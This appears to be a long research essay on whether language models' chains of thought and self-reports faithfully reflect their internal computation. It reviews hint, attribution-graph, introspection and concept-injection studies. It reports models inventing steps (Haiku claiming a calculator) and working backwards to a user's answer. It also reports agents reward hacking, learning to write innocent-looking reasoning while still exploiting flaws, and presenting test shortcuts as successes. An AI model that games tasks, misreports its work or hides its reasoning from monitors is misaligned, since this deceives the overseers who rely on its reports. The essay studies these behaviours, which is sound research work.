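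Young searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words about the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of chains and 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains and in none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer leaves little room to explain how the model reached it. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will seldom learn about the hint.

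### Calculating, inventing and working backwards

A hint experiment shows that the written reasoning leaves something out, but not what the network was doing while it wrote the steps it did include. Lindsey and colleagues examined what Claude 3.5 Haiku does during those steps, using the same kind of attribution graph as for 36+59. They compared three chains of thought whose text looks similar.

In one example, Haiku had to find $\sqrt{0.64}$. The graph shows the network computing the square root of 64 and using the result, as the written step implies, so this reasoning is faithful.

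Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and gave a number. The graph contains no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true. They add that the graph is incomplete, so the network may still have favoured digits that are common in cosines, which are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

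In the last case, the user asked for the same cosine multiplied by 5, but added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. The graph shows that the network worked in the opposite order. It divided the 4 from the user's remark by the 5 from the coming multiplication and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76, so a reader who checked the step might attribute the difference to rounding.

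To confirm this, the researchers changed the user's suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning always ended at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, it sometimes wavered but always came back to 8 as the root of 64. The researchers also suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" in the original network, and its output moved away from 0.8.

Without access to the network, anyone can change the suggested answer to tell whether the model is calculating or adjusting its reasoning to fit the suggestion. This test doesn't show how the reasoning is adjusted; the researchers needed the graph to find that out. It also doesn't help with the invented cosine, because there was no suggestion to change. The graphs are limited here too, because the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find and the method cannot show why Haiku attended to the user's answer.

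### Four criteria for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues propose four requirements for written reasoning that is supposed to explain an answer. They illustrate some of them with a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. To find the perimeter, the model should work out that the third side is 13 cm and add the three sides to get 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model correctly derives the 13 cm, then copies the 32 cm without mentioning the line. All four requirements apply to this unmentioned shortcut.

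*Causal relevance* requires each written step to affect the answer. A researcher can change the third side from 13 cm to 14 cm in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still answers 32 cm, the derivation of the third side was irrelevant.

*Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning. Here it comes from the planted line instead, which a researcher can show by deleting the line and seeing the answer return to 30 cm.

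*Completeness* requires the reasoning to disclose every critical cause of the answer. The reasoning must mention the planted line, but it need not describe every operation in the network.

*Soundness* requires the reasoning to follow the standards of correct argument. The last step fails, because 5, 12 and 13 add up to 30.

A written step can be relevant to a model's answer even if the answer doesn't depend on the calculation the step reports. If a researcher changed Haiku's written cosine from 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might well multiply by 5 and answer 3, which would make the step relevant. But Haiku's original answer of 4 did not depend on finding a cosine, because the user's suggestion had determined both the 0.8 and the 4.

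Barez and colleagues count soundness among four jointly necessary requirements, but they also grant that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason wrongly and report its wrong reasoning accurately. The second position is better. If a model adds 5, 12 and 13 and gets 32, a faithful account has to include that mistake. Sound reasoning can also be unfaithful. Had the planted line given the correct total of 30 cm, a model that copied it could have written a flawless argument without mentioning where it got the answer. Deleting the line would not expose the copying either, because the model could then do the sum and get 30 cm again.

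Hint experiments mainly test completeness. If a model rarely admits using the hint, that is evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but frequent admissions don't show whether the other steps affected the answer. Reasoning can be relevant but incomplete, like the loan model's, which influenced the recommendation without mentioning nationality. In tests of relevance, researchers delete or rewrite a step, which may create text that the model would never have produced. The answer may then change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered.

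Many researchers rely on chains of thought without running any such test. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. Among the 35 papers on medicine, 14 did so.

### When the shortcut itself takes work

Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to exploit hints for reward. The models used the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, according to Young. Baker and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with agents, models that act over many steps by running programs and using tools. Barez and colleagues report that the agents' chains of thought revealed *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring.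 The agents often wrote out what they were going to exploit.

Both studies used reinforcement learning, so this training does not always remove mentions of exploits from the written reasoning. A more promising explanation for their different results is how much thought the exploit needs. A hint in a multiple-choice question states the answer, which the network can copy in one forward pass. An agent in a complicated environment has to find a flaw and plan how to use it, which it may be unable to do without writing out its reasoning. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and training, so comparing them is not enough to confirm this explanation.

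What the reward covers also affects whether the reasoning mentions the shortcut. When Baker and colleagues made the reward depend on whether the chain of thought looked innocent, the models learned to write harmless reasoning and kept exploiting the flaws. The new reward put pressure on the text, but the exploits were no easier than before, so difficulty does not guarantee that a model will write down its plan in recognisable form.

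*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, directly tests the explanation based on difficulty. It used maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so the model was unlikely to guess them. If it got one right after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

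The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in a software project that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. For each clue, they measured how often the model could work out the answer without writing any reasoning. They called a clue trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and said it required a chain of thought if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. Three clues they reused from Anthropic's earlier experiments, including the professor's opinion, were trivial for every model they tested.

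Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This count uses what METR calls a "relaxed" standard of faithfulness. For example, suppose the clue is that the answer equals 7+8×2, and the model writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes the relaxed standard because the steps are visible, but fails the strict standard because the explanation of where they came from is false. On the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues.

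Written reasoning can reveal that a model used a clue even when it doesn't mention the clue. METR gave a second model the problem and the first model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well on trivial clues that the reasoning did not mention. One likely reason is that a sudden answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious. On an easier problem, a sudden answer would be weaker evidence, because the model could have solved it quickly without a clue.

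Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers wrote an admittedly unnatural prompt to encourage the models to use them. They recognise that the prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

The argument from difficulty is convincing for exploits that take planning, but it is weakest for the simplest shortcuts. A model can repeat a doctor's suspicion without any intermediate steps, and nothing forces it to write down that it is doing so. Even a shortcut that needs extra computation may not show up in the written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) finds that current models perform some consequential computation that leaves no readable trace in their output.

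### Naming a shortcut and recognising it as illegitimate

So far, an admission has meant that the model acknowledges the cue. A model can do that and still see nothing wrong with using it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It asked seven agents to improve a program that makes predictions from tables of numbers, and planted a shortcut in the data.

In one task, each row of the table belongs to an "entity", such as a user or a device, and the program has to predict a number

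$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is a list of 50 features, $\beta^{\top}x$ is the part of $y$ that depends on them, and $b_e$ is an offset specific to the entity $e$ that can't be predicted from the features. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can also predict the offset by looking up an entity's known values of $y$ and averaging them. The features account for about 40% of the variation in $y$ and the offsets for another 40%, so the look-up roughly doubles the share of the variation a program can predict. The look-up fails on a hidden test in which all the entities are new.

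Two language model judges agreed that the submitted program exploited a shortcut in 681 of 1,258 runs. A third model then classified what the agents had written about their work in those runs.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Made only general remarks about overfitting or new data | 225 | 33.0% |
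| Showed no awareness of a problem | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

In 404 runs, or 59.3%, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method. The text includes the agents' reports on their work as well as their reasoning along the way, so this is not an admission rate in Young's sense. The model that sorted the runs was inconsistent in 28 of the 675 with usable text, choosing a category that did not fit another part of its assessment.

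The 291 runs are the most revealing. An agent that writes "entities recur, so I average their earlier values" has stated the rule its program follows, so it passes the test of articulation. A reader who knows that the hidden test has new entities can predict the failure from that sentence. But the agent presents the rule as a discovery, so a search for signs of guilt, such as the word "cheat", will find nothing.

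The agent's position may be reasonable. A company that wants predictions about its existing customers should use what it knows about each of them, and the same look-up would be good practice there. The look-up is a shortcut here because the researchers wanted a program that also works for new entities. In half of the runs, the instructions asked for the best score and did not mention this aim. An agent that knows exactly what its program does may still not call the method illegitimate, because that also requires knowing what the task was meant to test.

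Agents differed greatly in how they described their shortcuts. In the runs where it took one, DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success 77.9% of the time, compared with 43.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and questioned the method 1.1% of the time, compared with 34.7%. Although Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its method more often, it also took shortcuts in more of its runs (69.4%, compared with 55.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro).

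In the other half of the runs, the instructions warned against relying on leaked or duplicated data, with overlapping entities named as an example. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent took the shortcut both with and without the warning. With the warning, the share of runs in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share in which it questioned the method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. These pairs exclude runs in which the warning stopped the agent from taking the shortcut. Across all seven agents, the warning reduced the rate of taking shortcuts only from 60.2% to 54.0%, but GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

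## Telling access to one's own workings from a good guess

An agent that writes "entities recur, so I average their earlier values" has described its program correctly, but anyone who read the program could have written the same sentence, so the description is not evidence of privileged access. Psychologists faced this problem with people decades before researchers faced it with language models.

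### People and their observers

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which something had measurably changed people's behaviour, and asked whether the people could report it. In one, Valins and Ray showed people who were afraid of snakes slides of snakes and slides of the word "shock", which were followed by an electric shock. The subjects also heard sounds they took for their own heartbeat, which sped up for the shock slides but never for the snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not heartbeats. They had apparently inferred that snakes did not frighten them much, but their answers showed no sign of this when the experimenters asked how frightened of snakes they were.

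Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour usually rely on common beliefs about what causes what. This would explain why people give reasons so readily and why those reasons are sometimes right. People relying on these beliefs will identify the real cause if it is noticeable and plausible, but not if it is neither.

Their argument depends on a comparison with observers, and it runs as follows:

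1. People who explained their own behaviour identified its causes no more accurately than observers who knew only the situation.
2. The observers could not look into anyone's mind, so they must have relied on common beliefs.
3. If the people had used some private access to the causes, they would have been more accurate than the observers.
4. So they did not use private access, and relied on common beliefs as well.
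5. So people have little or no access to the processes behind such behaviour.

The third step fails when the cause is obvious. Someone who drops a hot pan can say why, and so can anyone watching, but their agreement does not show that the person felt nothing. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) similarly objects that agreement between subjects and observers is a confounded test of subjects' access. Shared mistakes are better evidence, because when subjects and observers name the same wrong cause, it is hard to see where the subjects got it except from beliefs they share with the observers.

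Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, disputed the last step. They proposed that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, but have to infer an answer about anything they never attended to, and that inference may be wrong. On this account, the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected occurred because experimenters asked for the wrong information, or asked too late. People asked a general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", tend to reconstruct an answer, which they don't need to do when told to think aloud during a single trial.

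They also explained why some reports deserve more trust than others. A person who has solved a puzzle could easily say that they used subgoals without remembering anything about the solution. If they name particular subgoals, and these fit other evidence about how they solved it, their report is much less likely to be a guess.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often cannot access their reasons for what they do, which is most of what Nisbett and Wilson's examples show. But they reject generalizing from those cases to all verbal reports. A test for models should likewise specify what the model has to report, and this should be something a sensible outsider could not guess.

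### Two definitions and a thermometer

With language models, the observer can be a second model. In the case of the doctor who suspects reflux, researchers could ask the diagnosing model what swayed it, then give another model the same notes and diagnosis and ask what swayed the first. If both name the doctor's remark equally often, the first model's report is no evidence that it has access to its own workings. The comparison is cleaner than with people, because both models can receive the same text.

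Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection that does not require the model to have an advantage over outsiders. A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. In their first example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants, then said it had read the poem aloud several times while revising it. This report fails the definition because the model cannot read aloud and was most likely imitating what human writers say.

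Their second example uses the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. If the network gives the possible next tokens the probabilities $p_i$, then software that samples at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 94% and 6%, and at a temperature of 2 they become about 67% and 33%. The software makes this adjustment after the forward pass, so the network never receives the temperature as an input.

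Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then use that sentence to judge whether the model's sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report, so the report was accurate because the temperature had influenced it. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a minimal case of introspection, though they note that the model was not always right.

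In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature. When the man wakes, he reads the thermometer and says that he has a fever. His report is accurate and his body temperature caused it, but nobody would call this introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

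They therefore add a condition. A model introspects only if its way of learning about an internal state is more reliable than anything a third party could do at the same or lower computational cost. If $r(m)$ is the reliability of a method and $c(m)$ its cost, the model's own method $m$ has to satisfy

$$r(m)>r(m')\quad\text{for every outside method } m' \text{ with } c(m')\le c(m).$$

The limit on computation is necessary because an outsider with enough time and full access to the network could work out anything about it. The model's method need not be perfect, as long as it works better than the outsider's.

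Song and colleagues then tested the elephant example on four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google. They asked for a sentence that was "factual", "crazy" or neither, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

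A second study compared a model's judgement of its own sentence with the judgements of other models, which were given the same sentence and a description of the request. No judgement was better than guessing, and the models had no advantage with their own sentences. This result is stronger than the argument needed, because the reports in these conditions were not even accurate. Most of them would therefore fail the lightweight definition as well.

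A model could in principle have had an advantage in judging the temperature of its own text. It can check the probabilities it would have given the words, and a run of improbable words suggests a high temperature. Another model would give the words different probabilities, so it should judge the temperature less accurately. The models evidently did not use this method. But the experiment cannot show whether models have access to what goes on inside the network, because the temperature acts outside it.

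### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024, Binder and colleagues used the observer comparison, but gave their observer more help than Nisbett and Wilson gave theirs. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own replies, such as the second character, without writing any reasoning. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, to make the same predictions about Llama, using the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own replies about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them.

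The researchers also changed a model's behaviour through further training that contained no questions about the model itself. Its predictions about itself shifted with its new behaviour, which a memorised description of the old behaviour could not explain. But before the models were trained to predict their own behaviour, they did no better than always giving the most common answer, and after that training they still failed to predict longer outputs such as stories.

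Whether this is privileged access depends on whether a third party may run Llama. GPT-4o had only examples of Llama's past behaviour. Someone who can run Llama could give it the prompt and read off the second character, using about as much computation as asking Llama to predict it. Song and colleagues allow a third party to prompt the model in the temperature case, so on a strict reading of their definition Llama's prediction should not count either. They nevertheless cite the result as evidence of privileged access. For predictions of output, the definition needs to specify whether a third party may run the model being tested.

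In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same advantage in models without special training, using a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. In one test, a model predicts which word will come at a given position in its reply. In another, it sees one of its own replies and picks which of five similar questions produced it. In a third, it writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself. On average, models did better on their own behaviour than other models did, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, the other models had a harder task than those in the 2024 study, because they had not been trained on the behaviour they had to predict.

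The remaining test concerns ethical dilemmas. A model reasons in writing and then chooses between two actions. The researchers repeat this ten times to get a probability for each action. They then ask the model, without written reasoning, to predict what it would eventually choose, and they also ask it to choose immediately. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were, and Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has hidden access to its long-term behaviour.

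In Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the network's attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may predict its considered choice by considering the dilemma a little more, without using any knowledge of itself.

### Explanations that help an observer

Most people have little use for a model's prediction of the second character of its reply. The reasons it gives for its answers are more useful, and researchers can test them by checking whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

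A model might receive a description of a patient, say whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two respects and predicts what the first model will say about him, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation was "mainly his age" and the new patient is much younger, the predictor should expect the answer to change. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from real data on health, business and income, and from a collection of moral dilemmas.

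The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. The average score was highest on a set of diabetes cases, at 42.8%, and lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

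Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, which no one could have predicted from the stated principle.

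If a model sometimes answers at random, predictors will also get some of its answers wrong, however honest its explanations are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against treating single runs as definitive evidence about faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to check for this randomness. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

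This shows that the explanations are informative, but a good guess can be informative too. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a different model, from another family, that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
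| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Every model family did better with its own explanations, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the same benefit, so most of what an observer learns from an explanation is what any capable model would say about the case.

The remaining advantage may not come from access to internal workings either. The other model was explaining its own answer and had not been asked to work out the first model's reasons. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of the first model's decisions might do as well as the first model. Some models could also draw on their written reasoning, though Gemma 3, which writes none, still had an advantage, if the smallest of the five. In an online summary, Mayne and colleagues mention that models may have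 learned facts about themselves during training. A model could report such facts without observing its own workings.

### How agreement can hide an advantage

If the outsider is weak, a model can appear to have access that it lacks. A comparison can also hide access that exists, as Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) show in *Masked by Consensus*. They tested whether a model's activations contain private information about whether it will answer a question correctly. They trained probes on activations from the end of the question, before the answer begins, rather than asking the models anything. One probe read the model's own activations, and others read those of different models given the same text. All the probes had to predict whether the original model would be right.

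On ordinary sets of questions, reading the model's own activations gave little or no advantage over the best outsider. The three main models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, usually got the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. An outsider's own correctness would therefore be enough to predict whether another model answered a factual question correctly about 80% of the time.

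The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, for every model and data set, but still gave none on maths questions. The factual advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that the activations reflect whether the network has retrieved a stored fact.

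This selection of questions works against the outsider. If its activations contain a signal of its own success, that signal gives the wrong prediction for the other model on every question in the set, so the size of the advantage may be inflated. The advantage is still informative, because the outsider can be misled in this way only if models do carry private signals of success. Maths questions showed no advantage even under these conditions, so the negative result for maths is more secure than the positive result.

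The difference between factual questions and maths problems may have a simple explanation. A factual answer depends on what a particular model has stored, and the activations can reflect this before the answer begins. A maths problem is about equally hard for similar models, and much of the work that decides success happens after the question ends. In either case, information in the activations is only a precondition for self-knowledge, because a probe may be able to read information that the model can't put into words.

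### Planting a thought

In all of these experiments, an outsider could use the model's behaviour or the text to guess at its internal workings. *Concept injection* removes those clues by putting a state into the network that nothing in the text reveals. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first released in 2025.

Researchers record the network's activations on text about some concept, such as writing in capital letters, and subtract its activations on neutral text. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept. The researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. Then they add the list to its activations while asking whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

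Claude Opus 4.1 once answered immediately that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. An injected concept tends to influence what a model writes, so a model that had already written about shouting could infer the injection from its own words. Claude reported the injection before it had written any text that could have revealed it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with an injection and almost never reported an injection when there was none. A successful report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. If half of all trials contain an injection, a trial without a successful report still has about a 44% chance of containing an injection. Lindsey also warns against taking every detail of a report seriously.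 Claude's description of the thought as "overly intense" may have been an embellishment that the prompt encouraged.

#### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The models often detected that something had happened. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies to injected trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. It never claimed to detect an injection in the 30 trials without one.

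Of 4,733 wrong guesses it made, about three quarters were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When they were wrong, both models fell back on common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the injected concept. If they had even a vague impression of the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, as someone who half remembers the word "violin" might say "cello".

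A model may name the added concept correctly without having recognised it. Adding the list for "bread" to the activations makes a model more likely to say "bread" on any topic, so a model that detects a disturbance and then has to name a thought may say "bread" for that reason alone. In a further test, the researchers replaced "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the concept's name. This increased correct naming considerably more than it increased detection, which suggests that the two have different causes.

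Some of the detection may not be genuine either, because an injection can make a model more likely to agree with strange suggestions. At one layer and strength, Qwen said in 29% of its coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that it could detect Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers the researchers relied on, claims of an injected thought were more common than such answers, so they conclude that some of the detection is real. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a true signal that something has happened comes with an invented account of what it was.

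#### Access without introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the detection is about the model's own states. They added trials in which they left the activations untouched but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When Llama 3.1 70B could choose only between an injected thought and no interference, it often classified these trials as injections too. When it could also choose "the text was manipulated", it did little better than chance. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference. The models may detect that something is odd without being able to distinguish a change in the text from a change in their own activations.

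Lederman and Mahowald's results limit this explanation. When they replaced "Ok" with an unexplained word such as "Bread" but injected nothing, neither of their models reported an injection, even though the text was plainly odd. So models do not treat every oddity as an injected thought. The two studies used different models and prompts, and in both, small changes in wording had large effects. Neither study could include Claude, because outsiders cannot alter its activations.

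Singh and colleagues concede that the original experiment gives the model privileged access by design, since the injection is in the activations and not in the text, but they deny that this is enough for introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its activations. When it judges whether a film review is favourable, it uses activations that a reader of the review cannot see, but nobody calls that introspection. In their view, introspection requires a second process that takes the first one as its object. Each process should then be able to fail without the other, as when a model answers correctly but is wrongly unsure of its answer. Behaviour alone cannot show that the second process exists, so researchers would have to find it in the network.

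In one "biofeedback" experiment, Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama sentences with labels computed from its own activations, and it learned to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that the labels largely followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical. When they used labels computed from an arbitrary pattern of activations, unrelated to meaning, Llama did hardly better than it would have by always giving the most common label. The earlier success is therefore not evidence that Llama has access to its activations, because it could have guessed those labels from the sentences' meaning. The later failure doesn't prove that it lacks access, since an arbitrary pattern may be too hard to learn from a few examples.

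Someone who only wants reliable reports may not care whether a second process produces them. If a model always correctly reported when a doctor's remark had influenced its answer, its users would benefit regardless of how it produced the report. The requirement for a second process matters more for predicting where the reports will stay reliable. A process that monitors the network in general might detect states that nobody has tested, whereas a reaction to one kind of disturbance probably would not.

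### Which results concern the steps

Most of the evidence for a self-advantage concerns what a model will output. This includes the predictions about characters, words and dilemmas, and the signals of success on factual questions, which researchers had to read with a probe. The study of 18 models concerns the factors behind an answer, but only indirectly, because it measures whether an explanation helps predict the model's answer in the next case. An explanation such as "mainly his age" can pass this test without showing how the network used the age.

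None of these comparisons required a model to describe the steps of a computation. Naphade and colleagues did not test models' knowledge of their own parameters and circuits, partly because they consider it very limited even in large models. Apart from work that trains models to explain their activations, concept injection comes closest, because experimenters ask the model about a state inside the network. But a step is a relation between states. To describe how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have had to report that a feature for sums near 92 was active, and also that this feature and the one for sums ending in 5 together led to 95. The injection experiments have not clearly shown that models can do even the first part. The open models seem to detect only that something unusual has happened, and nothing unusual happens when a network adds two numbers normally.

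## Why some internal states are easier to report than others

Models can sometimes report that they like risk, but nobody has clearly shown one reporting the steps it uses to subtract two numbers. There are three proposed explanations for this gap. One is that models learn to explain and learn to compute separately. Another is that a network makes only some of its internal states available to the parts that produce words. The third, which is only a conjecture, is that a model can report what it has learned as part of its character. All three could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

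### Learning to explain and learning to compute

Lindsey and colleagues attribute Haiku's wrong account of how it adds 36 and 59 to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned the explanation from descriptions of carrying the one in its training text, while training on the sums in that text reinforced any method that produced the right digits.

If models' accounts of their methods come only from human descriptions, a model should explain a task the way people usually do, whatever its network does. Suppose researchers trained one copy of a model to add by rotating angles and another to add digit by digit. Both copies should say that they carry the one. If each copy described its own method without being trained to describe it, this explanation would be wrong.

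The table-lookup experiment fits this explanation, since no human text describes that puzzle and the models could not name the hidden subtraction. But imitation cannot explain how GPT-4o partly reported preference weights that researchers had drawn at random, or why a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's reports became much more accurate during training that never asked for reports. In those cases, learning to do something also changed what the model could say about it. Separate learning therefore explains why a model's reports can differ from what it does, but not why some reports are accurate.

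### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures which words an activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it also changes the activations in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. A *Jacobian* is the table of these sensitivities, with an entry for how much each number in the final activation moves when one number in the earlier activation moves. The researchers averaged this table over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

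$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

The network normally ends by multiplying its final activation by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token a score. The lens skips the layers in between and applies this last step early:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words for one layer and one position.

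The averaging matters because an activation can make a word likely for reasons specific to one passage. For example, an activation for "spider" makes "eight" likely if the next word should be a number of legs. Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages mostly removes these effects and leaves the words that the activation promotes in general.

Each token has its own direction in the network's activations. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside it. Readable content appears about a third of the way through the network, and in the last few layers the next word of the output replaces it.

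### Reporting, holding in mind and reasoning silently

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens listed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens picks out directions that affect what the model says.

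A better test is whether the model can also report the same concept from activity outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations for many concepts and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only 6% to 7% of the variation. The researchers then swapped one concept for another using each part separately, at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

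The researchers also asked the model to hold something in mind while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the model copied the sentence while the lens listed "orange". When it was told to work out 3²−2, the lens listed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". This is good evidence that the J-space can hold things the model is not saying. It is weaker evidence of deliberate control, because just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly helped keep it out, though calling the concept irrelevant to the task did help.

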